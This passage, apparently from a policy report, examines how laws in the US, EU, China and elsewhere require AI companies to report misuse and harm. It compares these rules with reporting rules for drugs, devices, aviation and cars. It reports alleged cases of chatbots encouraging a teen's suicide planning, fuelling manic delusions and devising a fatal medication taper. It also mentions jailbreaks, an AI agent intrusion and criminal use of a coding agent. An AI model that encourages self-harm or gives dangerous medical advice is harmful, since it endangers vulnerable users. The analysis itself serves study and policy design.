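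Supporters of a lower threshold can point out that users have already lost much of their privacy, because OpenAI's software scans conversations and its staff read the flagged ones. But reporting a user to the police carries further risks, since a company can close an account, while the police can search a home or detain someone. Supporters would answer the privacy objection better by proposing limits on what the company sends, for example to the passages that caused concern and the details needed to identify the user, and by requiring the police to get a court order for the rest.

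A mistaken referral can itself do harm. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail, in a statement that Edelson quotes, that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. The company had an interest in defending its decision, but the concern is reasonable, and an unexpected visit by armed police could be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis. Police don't have to respond that way to every referral, though. NCMEC's work suggests sending uncertain cases to a specialist organisation to check before any officer visits. Threats of violence would be harder to sort than images, because the organisation would have to predict what someone will do.

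The hardest objection to assess is that reporting may deter people who want help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may confide in a chatbot, but may stop if the conversation could reach the police. They would then lose any help the chatbot might have given, and the company would get no warning. No one knows how large this effect is. It is probably larger if companies keep their reporting criteria secret, since users will then assume that anything they say about violence could be reported.

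Bill C-34 offers a partial answer by requiring a different response at a lower threshold. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The same would apply to suicide and self-harm, which raise separate questions about reporting. Companies could then reserve police referrals for cases that a trained reviewer finds credible.

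On balance, the arguments support dropping imminence as a necessary condition, but not credibility or human review. In the invented example, mistaken referrals multiply quickly when reviewers become less selective. Whether the added cases would justify the added mistakes depends on error rates, which companies should publish.

### Sharing what misusers do

A police referral deals with one user and does little to warn other developers about the method that user found. The industry relies on voluntary reports for such warnings. As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed eight threat reports from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google, but found none on Meta's frontier models.

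In one of them, from August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave the authorities technical details of the attack. Ransoms of that size are far below the $1 billion threshold in the American frontier laws, so those laws would probably not have required a report even if they had been in force.

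Threat reports can also cover attempts that fail. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to romance scammers and to Chinese law enforcement (Reuters, *From dating scams to fake lawyers*, 2026). One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the user had also asked it to edit status reports, which revealed a much wider operation. A rule limited to actual harm caused by the model would not have covered the refused request, and might not have covered anything the company learned from it.

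These reports cover only cases that the company caught and chose to publish, and the company also decides when to publish them. Readers therefore can't use the reports to work out how common a kind of misuse is or to compare developers.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed in March 2025 to privately share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people who try to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and evidence of capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biology or hacking. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, which includes profiling attackers and improving safeguards. The Forum says the first year brought concrete improvements at member companies, but it hasn't said what they were.

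This arrangement suits a new jailbreak well, but it doesn't clearly cover a person who seems likely to attack a school. The Forum's threats category covers attacks on models, and its capabilities category covers what models can do. If OpenAI bans such a user without telling the police, that person can open an account with another member, and the published terms don't provide for warning that member.

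## When is harm from a chatbot conversation reportable?

A chatbot can also harm users who don't want to hurt anyone else, by encouraging self-harm, reinforcing a delusion or giving dangerous medical advice. These are the clearest examples of unsafe output, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would almost never require a company to report them. The EU's rules can require it if the model is powerful enough. Several US states instead require chatbot companies to publish how often they refer users to crisis services, which doesn't measure how often chatbots harm users.

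### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say in their complaint that he first used ChatGPT for homework and gradually began to confide in it. They allege that the chatbot was discussing methods of suicide with him by January 2025 and helping him plan his death by April. They also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions by Adam.

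OpenAI replied in November 2025 that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

The company also argued that if anything had caused the death, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to the filing quoted by Futurism, which also reports OpenAI's claim that he had broken its terms of service. His use may have been misuse if the term covers whatever the developer forbids, but not if it requires an intent to hurt someone else, which he didn't have. "Unforeseeable" is the hardest of these words to defend, because if OpenAI's software really did flag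 his mentions of suicide more than 200 times, the company had built a detector for this use.

The court filing alleges that his misuse "caused or contributed to" the harm, so the argument may only shift part of the blame to him. If a reporting law exempted misuse, the same argument could mean that the company didn't have to report the harm at all.

The case also shows why it is so hard to establish the cause of a suicide. The same conversations can contain more than 100 suggestions to seek help and 1,275 mentions of suicide, but neither count is enough to determine whether he would have died without the chatbot, which is the but-for test of causation. Both sides can cite his earlier suicidal thoughts, which make it more plausible that he would have died anyway but also made him the kind of user whom encouragement was most likely to harm.

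The claims were still undecided in March 2026, when the law-journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicted that such cases would probably depend on causation and their particular facts. According to the article, courts are unlikely to apply strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, because they have usually treated software as a service. Many more suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. One of that month's private suits, from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026), concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

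### Delusions and medical advice

The other two kinds of unsafe output raise different problems of proof. In a 2026 suit, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking until he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). He also blames a lack of safeguards, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, which appears to cover the same suit. Cause and effect are hard to separate here because a manic person may talk to a chatbot for hours, so heavy use could be a symptom of the episode as well as something that made it worse.

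Cause should be easier to trace when the harm comes from medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. If the conversation survives, a doctor can compare the schedule with what she took and when she died, though she may have meant to stop the medicine anyway. This case resembles that of the pharmacy customer and her blood thinner, except that this patient died.

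### What OpenAI's estimates measure

Lawsuits give little indication of how common such conversations are. OpenAI's latest published estimates appear to date from October 2025. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes the company's finding that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a psychosis- or mania-related emergency. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental* gives the equivalent share for suicide and converts both shares into counts, using OpenAI's figures of 800 million weekly users and 18 billion weekly messages.

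| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Users per week | Messages per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 | about 1.8 million |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | about 9 million |

These figures measure what users wrote, not how the chatbot affected them. Someone who was suicidal before opening the app, someone the chatbot pushed towards suicide and someone it talked out of suicide all count the same. The woman with epilepsy might not have counted, because a question about tapering a medicine is a sign of neither condition. Multiplying the weekly numbers by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people presumably appear week after week.

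Suppose, using an invented death rate, that one in 5,000 of the 1.2 million users would die by suicide within a year whatever the chatbot did. The chatbot would have caused none of these 240 deaths, but each user would have a record of a conversation about suicide. A law that required a report whenever a user died after such a conversation would produce reports of all 240 deaths, plus any that the chatbot did cause, and the authority would have to tell them apart.

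The estimate by Mengesha and colleagues comes closer to measuring the model's behaviour because it counts bad responses. But most people who get a bad response don't die, and nobody knows how many of those who do die would have lived without it.

### Serious psychological harm in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a death or serious harm to someone's health can be a serious incident, and the Commission's draft guidance counts a psychological disease that seriously impairs daily life as such harm. A manic episode that put someone in hospital would surely qualify, but a few unhappy days spent believing that a chatbot was conscious probably would not. Many cases will fall between these two, and a company can seldom tell from a conversation how well someone is coping at work or at home.

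An ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so the draft guidance doesn't cover it. But the Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models uses the same basic definition of reportable harm. If a psychological illness is serious enough to report when a hiring tool causes it, it should also be reportable when one of these models causes it through a chatbot.

If Adam Raine had lived in Lyon and died today, OpenAI would have ten days to report his death after learning that its model was involved, provided it thought a causal link at least reasonably likely. His breach of the terms of service wouldn't matter, because the Code has no exemption for misuse. But OpenAI could decline to report on the ground that ChatGPT did not cause the death, which is what it told the Californian court.

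A reasonable likelihood is much less than proof, though, so a company can report a death and deny in court that it was responsible without contradicting itself. Its lawyers might still worry that the family could ask to see the report.

Whether harm is reportable can also depend on the size of the model. The California Legislature's analysis *SB 243* (2025) describes a Belgian man who took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which had reportedly encouraged him. If a small company's companion app did the same today using a modestly sized model, Article 55 wouldn't apply, however bad the conversation was. Yet small companion apps may well have weaker safeguards than ChatGPT.

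### Why one death falls outside the frontier laws

In California, New York and Illinois, a single death counts as a critical safety incident only if it results from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit a fatal act fits neither category, unless "loss of control" covers every model that ignores its safety training, which legislators are very unlikely to have meant.

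Encouraging self-harm also isn't on the list of conduct that can make a harm catastrophic. The list does include conduct that would be murder if a human did it, but encouraging a suicide is usually a separate crime. If sixty users died by suicide over a year, the deaths would therefore fail the listed-conduct test and probably the single-incident test too.

### California's chatbot laws

California has dealt with these harms through separate laws on companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. The bill excludes bots used only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the pharmacy's chatbot. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, thinks the definition could also cover multipurpose assistants,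 even if companionship isn't their main purpose.

SB 243 requires the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available in California, to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. As part of this, the chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, each operator must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report, which the office will publish. It has three parts:

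- how many crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts;
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from responding in ways that involve suicidal thoughts or actions.

The report does not include deaths, injuries or bad answers. If each of ChatGPT's "more than 100" suggestions to Adam Raine had come with a crisis referral, OpenAI's total would have risen by more than 100, but the report would not have included how the conversations ended. Neither the woman with epilepsy nor someone with a delusion would add to the total unless they had also mentioned suicide.

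The number of referrals is also hard to interpret. A company that issues twice as many referrals as it did last year may have more users in distress, better detection, or a chatbot that shows the hotline number in response to harmless messages. Dividing by the number of users would help a little, but the law allows the report to include "only the information listed", and the number of users isn't listed.

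A draft from July 2025 would have produced more useful information. It required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often the chatbot brought up suicide. The second count would at least have measured the model's conduct. TechNet and other trade groups objected that yearly reports and independent audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much reducing the risk. That objection is weak for the counts, because OpenAI published similar estimates about its users a few months later. Cost to the state was not an obstacle either, because its health department expected to manage with existing staff. The enacted law still requires neither count.

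In September 2026, California enacted SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported it. The bill's title, listed in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), shows that it amends only one section of SB 243, so the yearly reporting requirement appears unchanged.

Adam's Law is the first of these laws to impose a duty after an individual death, but it doesn't require the operator to tell the state. According to the enacted text posted by CalMatters (2026), an operator that knows a child user has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations" must notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. These duties start in July 2027.

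The phrase "based on" is ambiguous. It could mean that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations, which makes sense for an injury but not for a death, because the child couldn't have reported it. Or it could mean that the conversations led to the harm, in which case an operator that denies causation could also deny having any duty. Under either reading, a family or an investigator will need the records to argue about cause, so it would be safer to require an operator to keep them whenever it learns that a child user has died by suicide.

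The law does more to let other people report harm than to make operators report it. Operators must let third parties tell them about incidents that put children at risk, and by January 2028 the attorney general must set up a way for consumers to complain about companion chatbots. A bereaved parent will then be able to tell the state about a death that the operator need not report. Independent audits, required from 2029 for the largest operators, might uncover a pattern of such deaths, but the attorney general receives only a summary unless there is cause to ask for the full report.

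### Other states

Oregon and Washington passed companion-chatbot laws in March 2026 that take effect in January 2027. Both rely on the same yearly number as California.

| Rule | What the company must do | Who learns of it | Would it have revealed Adam Raine's death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Report an individual death or serious harm to health | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Probably, if he had died in the EU and the company accepted that a causal link was reasonably likely |
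| California's SB 243 | Report yearly referrals and protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention, then the public | No |
| California's Adam's Law | Notify a parent and keep the conversations | The parent | Not to any authority |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | Publish yearly referrals and protocol | The public | No |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Publish yearly referrals and protocol | The public | No |

Even these totals won't be fully comparable. Gluck notes that Washington's protocols must also cover eating disorders, so the same chatbot could issue more referrals under Washington's rules than under Oregon's. Oregon and California require "evidence-based" methods for detecting or measuring suicidal thoughts, while Washington requires only reasonable ones.

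MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states had enacted AI companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, although it lists only eleven. All of these laws require a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, but fewer seem to require any figures. One version of a bill in the Colorado General Assembly would require operators to report to the attorney general every year on the protocol, but not on what happened to users. The *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from the campaign group Fairplay, goes further and would make companies publish key safety metrics for their users.

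### Individual reports or yearly totals?

Mandatory reports of individual events can show how one conversation went wrong, while mandatory published totals can show whether a model is getting better or worse across millions of conversations, if they count the right events.

Totals work well for harms that are spread thinly over many users. Suppose an update doubles the share of conversations about suicide in which a chatbot encourages the user, from 1% to 2%. A reviewer who checks 10,000 such conversations before the update and 10,000 after it would find about 100 bad ones and then about 200, a difference far too large to be chance. If the same update raised deaths among users from 240 a year to 250, nobody could detect the increase from death reports, because the number would often vary by more than ten from year to year anyway. Counting conversations also doesn't require the reviewer to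 decide what caused any particular death.

Referral totals can't do this, because they leave out the bad answers. It would be more useful to report, for each model version, how many conversations raised the subject and in what share of them the chatbot responded badly. The same method would work for medical advice and delusions, which the referral totals miss almost entirely. Outsiders would need to check the results, since a company grading its own chatbot can improve its results by grading more generously.

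Privacy is another argument for reporting totals. A report on a suicide may contain very intimate things the person wrote, and SB 243 and Oregon's law both keep personal information out of their yearly reports. An individual report could leave out the name and quote only the relevant parts, but people in a small town might still recognise the case.

Totals hide extreme cases, which is a serious weakness. A chatbot that responds well in 99.9% of conversations may still have spent three months helping one child plan his death. Long conversations may be especially dangerous. Adam's Law restricts chatbots' memory of earlier conversations with children partly because memory may degrade the safeguards, and it mentions limits on long exchanges as one remedy. Reading a single transcript from beginning to end might reveal this decline, which a sample of separate answers could miss.

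There is a good case for reporting deaths individually as well as in totals, because a known death with a surviving transcript is rare and informative. Individual reports of bad advice that does little harm, or of delusions that a chatbot makes slightly worse, would be too numerous to read and too unclear about cause to be very useful.

Yearly publication is slow for either purpose. California's first referral figures will cover 2026 and will be due in July 2027 at the earliest. By then, many users will be talking to a different model.

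## How do older reporting systems treat misuse and severity?

Nobody in the United States clearly has to report the pharmacy customer's bleeding to an AI authority, but her case does count under the reporting system for the blood thinner she took. Medicines, medical devices, aircraft, cars and computer networks all have rules about which harms a company must report. Nearly all the rules that deal with injury cover death and serious harm, but they differ much more on misuse. Drug regulators include it, device regulators exclude part of it, aviation investigators hand it to the police, and the US rules for automated cars don't address it.

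### Medicines: an overdose is an adverse reaction

US drug regulations count any harmful event associated with the use of a drug as an adverse experience, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. The definition specifically includes harm from abuse and from accidental or intentional overdose. EU law once covered only harm at normal doses, but a 2010 amendment extended its definition of an adverse reaction to include harm from medication errors, misuse and abuse. If the maker of the blood thinner hears about the bleeding, it has to record the event whether the woman miscounted, followed bad advice or meant to hurt herself.

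Volunteers in drug trials mostly follow instructions, so trials reveal little about how people take drugs at home. Reports of overdoses help fill this gap by showing how dangerous a triple dose is, whether two packets look too alike, and whether people have started taking the drug for fun. A regulator can then demand smaller packs or a clearer leaflet without deciding who was at fault.

Severity mainly affects how soon the report is due. In the EU, a company has 15 days to report a serious reaction and 90 days to report any other. A reaction is serious if it kills, threatens life, disables, causes a birth defect or puts someone in hospital. The American 15-day deadline applies only to serious reactions that are also unexpected, meaning that the label doesn't mention them. Bleeding is a well-known risk of blood thinners, so American regulators would probably learn about this case later, in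 a periodic report. The American rule requires faster reporting when a reaction is unexpected, whereas the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI would exempt some harm because the use was unexpected.

A drug's label records what the drug is for and its known effects, so a reporter can check whether a harm was unexpected. No such document exists for a model that drafts letters, writes code and answers questions about medication. "Associated with the use" is also a manageable test for a drug that a few million people take. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, almost every kind of harm will happen to someone who has recently used it, whether or not the chatbot contributed.

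### Medical devices: use error and abnormal use

Device regulators divide misuse into use error and abnormal use. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. For example, a nurse might set an infusion pump to 50 instead of 5.0 because the decimal point is hard to see. Abnormal use is a deliberate departure from normal use that the manufacturer could not reasonably have prevented by designing the controls better.

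British guidance on *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* requires manufacturers to report an incident caused by use error if it meets the ordinary reporting criteria. In one of its examples, a connector breaks after someone attaches it to a syringe it doesn't fit, and the patient gets the medicine late. The guidance describes this as inappropriate use, but also as a reason to check whether the instructions were good enough. By contrast, under EU guidance that preceded the current device regulation, manufacturers did not need to report abnormal use.

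This distinction would work well for some AI misuse. Someone who tricks a model into giving weapons advice acts deliberately, but if a better filter would have stopped them, the second condition isn't met and the event would be reportable. The swindler's polite business letter would be exempt, because no reasonable filter could have caught it. The first condition is harder to apply because it depends on what normal use is, which a manual can define for a pump but not for a general-purpose model.

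The American test for whether a device caused harm is deliberately weak. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer must report within 30 days of receiving information from any source that "reasonably suggests" its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. The 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations includes cases where the device "was or may have been a factor", and lists user error alongside malfunction, poor design and bad labelling. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, tells hospitals that it is enough for the device to have "merely been a factor".

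This standard is much easier to meet than the but-for test. If the pharmacy's chatbot were a medical device, its maker would not need to work out whether the woman had also misread the leaflet. Companies can accept it partly because, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the event.

Device law also gives hospitals and similar facilities, which are in a position to see the harm, their own duty to report deaths and serious injuries (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). This works for an infusion pump at the bedside, but less well for a chatbot that the doctors may never hear about.

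### Faults that repeat

An American device manufacturer must also report a malfunction that has hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. In the version of the pharmacy story where a pharmacist stops the woman in time, a device maker would probably still have to report the chatbot's answer.

Recurrence matters even more for models than for pumps, because a loose wire may affect only one pump, while every customer's copy of a model has the same weights. If the chatbot gives the dangerous dose in one of every 2,000 answers about missed tablets, and 40,000 customers ask each month, it will give about 20 dangerous answers a month until someone fixes the model. But the company can't tell from one bad answer whether the rate is one in 2,000 or one in 20 million. To judge whether a repeat was likely, it would have to ask the model the question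 many thousands of times, in different wordings.

The EU has a further rule for minor harms that accumulate. According to European Commission guidance on trend reports, device manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. For example, 400 nosebleeds could meet this test even if none were reportable alone. The rule suits software that a company updates for all users at once, but it requires a baseline for each kind of harm. Model developers can't list every way a model can go wrong, unlike thermometer makers, whose products go wrong in only a few ways.

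EU device rules also cover harm that results from someone's decision. A laboratory test injures almost no one directly, but a false result can lead a doctor to give the wrong treatment. *MDCG adds four questions to vigilance terms guidance to comply with MDR/IVDR* (Al-Faruque, 2024) describes how EU regulators clarified their guidance on such indirect harm. The guidance, as quoted in Casus Consulting's *MDCG 2023-3 Rev. 1*, includes harm that follows from a medical decision, or from action taken or not taken, on the basis of the test's result. The woman's case has the same structure, because she swallowed her tablets on the basis of a chatbot's answer. But unlike a chatbot, a laboratory test answers one question, usually for a trained reader, and its maker knows which wrong answers are dangerous.

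### Aviation: one notice, then two kinds of investigation

Aviation separates accidents from attacks more firmly than medicine does. The international rules on accident investigation aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and their definition of an accident leaves out injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other. Investigators who suspect sabotage or a hijacking must tell the security authorities. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, but it must hand the lead to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, determines that a crash may have been an intentional crime.

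The separation comes after the first report, though. An American airline has to notify the NTSB of a crash immediately, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. Whether the cause was a cracked turbine or a bomb affects who investigates, but not whether the airline has to report the crash. Reporting first and establishing the cause later would have suited Hugging Face in July 2026, when it knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whether a person had sent it.

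Aviation also has a severity threshold that a busy manager can apply. Under the NTSB's rules, an injury is serious if it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours, starting within a week of the accident. It is also serious if it breaks a bone other than a finger, a toe or the nose, damages an internal organ, or causes severe bleeding or burns over more than 5% of the body. The pharmacy customer's four nights in hospital would qualify. These rules show that regulators can write the measurable standard that Gomez and colleagues find missing for AI, at least for physical injury, though they don't cover harms such as delusions or ruined reputations.

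Near misses go to a separate system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, controllers and mechanics can describe their own mistakes. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard of voluntary reporting. NASA runs it for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and removes the names from reports, which the FAA generally can't use to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had. The protection has limits that matter for misuse. It doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot who broke a rule on purpose can't avoid a penalty by reporting it.

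The model has not transferred well. American railways set up a close copy, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left. Wei and Heim doubt that it would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and keep technical details secret, and where very few workers belong to the unions that help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. Pilots value immunity because they have licences to protect, but chatbot users have no licence, and swindlers would never report. A confidential AI channel could therefore attract reports from engineers who had seen a near miss during testing, but it would reveal very little about misuse.

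### Automated cars: no question of cause

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The order covers automated driving, in which the car drives itself, and driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but a person must supervise it. The main condition for reporting is that the system was in use at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Nobody has to decide whether the software caused the crash, so the reports include cases where another driver ran into the back of a stationary robotaxi. They also include a clear case of misuse, in which a driver fell asleep while relying on driver assistance.

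A revision that took effect in June 2025 kept this approach but cut the number of minor and hurried reports.

| | Before the revision | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Minor crashes of cars that drive themselves | Monthly report of any property damage | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000 |
| Driver-assistance crash in which the only trigger is that a car was towed away | Reportable | Not reportable |

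The five-day report covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Even after the revision, a crash in which a self-driving car does $1,500 of damage to a parked van is reportable, while misuse of a frontier model that does $900 million of damage generally isn't, unless it falls into another category of the state laws.

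NHTSA's older dealings with carmakers suggest why it would prefer facts, such as whether an airbag went off, to judgments, which are much easier to dispute. It once required manufacturers to hand over documents about safety defects, but the requirements were unclear about which documents counted. According to Wei and Heim, manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and insisted that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for exactly the problems NHTSA had identified.

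Crashes, however, are unusually easy to regulate. A crash happens at one place and time, and the car records whether the system was on. A chatbot's advice may cause harm three weeks later in another country, and no 30-second window could connect the advice to the harm. A rule that covered any injury to a recent user would include far too many cases.

### What the nine industries have in common

Wei and Heim looked for wider patterns by studying reporting in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system along seven dimensions:

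- its goal, which is either learning or accountability
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- how close to harm an event must come
- whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary
- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing the company or punishing it

None of the seven is about whether somebody meant harm. The third comes closest, since an attack on a system is a security incident. But the longer version of the study gives the example of a jailbreak that leads to property damage, which is both a security and a safety incident, and leaves open whether such cases should go through one system or two.

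The industries treat severity fairly consistently. Mandatory reporting usually applies to grave harm that has already occurred, and the reports usually go to a regulator. These reports can provide most of what a regulator knows. One analysis estimated that manufacturers' compulsory reports make up 90% of those in MedWatch, the FDA's central database. Voluntary channels collect the near misses and small faults that mandates leave out, and they work better when run by an agency that can't punish anyone. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts couldn't obtain the report. Regulators may also avoid inviting reports that would make them look bad.

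Several overlapping reporting channels can be better than one. Researchers estimated that FAA systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one main system, but air-traffic staff supplied 7% of them and added detail to another 7%. But the overlap has to be organised. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate each other, which makes the data hard to combine.

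The study is more useful for learning how reporting systems are built than for judging whether they work. Wei and Heim selected industries that already had robust reporting, all in one country, and did not weigh costs against benefits. They also do not recommend a threshold. They say it is unclear whether AI rules should list reportable events, define them by outcome, or invite reports of anything that looks wrong.

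### China's graded thresholds

American and European AI laws mostly have a single cut-off for each kind of harm. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, sort incidents into four grades. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) lists the numerical thresholds for the top three grades, and an incident needs to meet only one of a grade's thresholds to fall into it.

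| More than | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People whose personal data leaked | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss (yuan) | 5 million | 20 million | 100 million |
| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| People who lost water, power or similar services | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

The lowest grade, "general", covers lesser incidents and has no numerical thresholds. Lawyers disagree about whether companies must report these incidents. Latham & Watkins thinks they must, but Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) treats "relatively major" as the minimum. The second reading is better because Section 4 of the measure requires companies to grade an incident first and then report it if it falls in one of the top three grades, according to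 the unofficial translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025), operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident and most other companies have four. The grade also affects how quickly officials must act, because a provincial office that receives a "major" report has an hour to pass it to the national authority. A company that doesn't yet know the cause can send the basic facts and add the rest within 24 hours. A full analysis, including who was responsible, is due within 30 days after the incident ends.

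The Chinese measure doesn't separate misuse from malfunction. It covers harm to networks, systems or data from human actions, attacks, faulty software or natural disasters. In the earlier example of a gang that attacks a hospital supplier, human supervision kept the attack outside the American state laws, but that supervision would be irrelevant under the Chinese measure. The supplier would have to report within hours, and a loss of five million yuan (about $700,000) would be enough to require a report, compared with $1 billion in California.

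But the duty would fall on the supplier, as the operator of the damaged network, and not on the model's developer. It would also cover only damage to computers and data, so it would not apply if a model talked a pensioner out of her savings or told a patient to take three tablets.

### Countries that borrow a channel

Most governments have no developed rule on AI incidents, so they rely on existing reporting duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen countries, none of which hosts a frontier developer. It identifies 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no such provision of their own, although two of those, France and Germany, are bound by EU law.

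They argue that an enforceable duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a penalty. Only three of the 27 provisions have both a deadline and a penalty. Two are in EU law, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts. Nineteen of the 27 have no penalty. Outside the EU, developers have no binding duty to report serious AI incidents in any of these places.

Eight of the 27 send reports through channels built for financial crime, cyberattacks, data and health breaches, or online safety. This helps because the regulator already knows the companies and has power over them. But these channels usually keep their original reporting triggers, so serious harm from an AI system may not be reportable if it doesn't leak personal data, interrupt a service or produce a suspicious payment.

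Israel's money-laundering authority has addressed this for misuse by telling banks and similar firms to file a report when they suspect that someone, including a customer, has used generative AI or a deepfake. The reports go through the existing channel, but officials can later pick out the ones about AI misuse. India has similarly added AI-assisted hacking to the events that companies must report to its cybersecurity agency within six hours. In both countries, the businesses that encounter the misuse file the reports, so the model's developer may never hear of it.

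Sources disagree on whether South Korea mandates reporting for general-purpose AI. Wei and Heim list it among the jurisdictions that do, but Schwab and colleagues went through its AI statute and decree provision by provision and found no reporting channel in either. They found only voluntary guidelines for financial companies, which recommend an immediate report if an AI incident might become systemic. Their reading is more detailed and probably right, though a draft notice that was out for consultation in mid-2026 may change the position.

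The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and judged that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Borrowing works worst for faults that reach every user of a model. Each of the 27 provisions covers what one company or public body can see of its own operations, and none creates an organisation to combine the reports. Suppose an update makes a popular model reveal bank customers' details in India, South Korea and Chile. India's cybersecurity agency might receive a report within six hours, and the Korean financial supervisor might receive a voluntary one. Chile has no AI reporting duty, so a report there would depend on its ordinary banking and privacy laws. Each authority that received a report would see a problem at a local bank, and nobody would have the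 job of noticing that all three banks used the same model.

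## Can the cause be established in time to report?

If a rule treats misuse differently from other failures, a company has to know what caused an incident before deciding whether to report it. Reporting deadlines for AI incidents range from 24 hours to 15 days, and a full investigation often takes longer.

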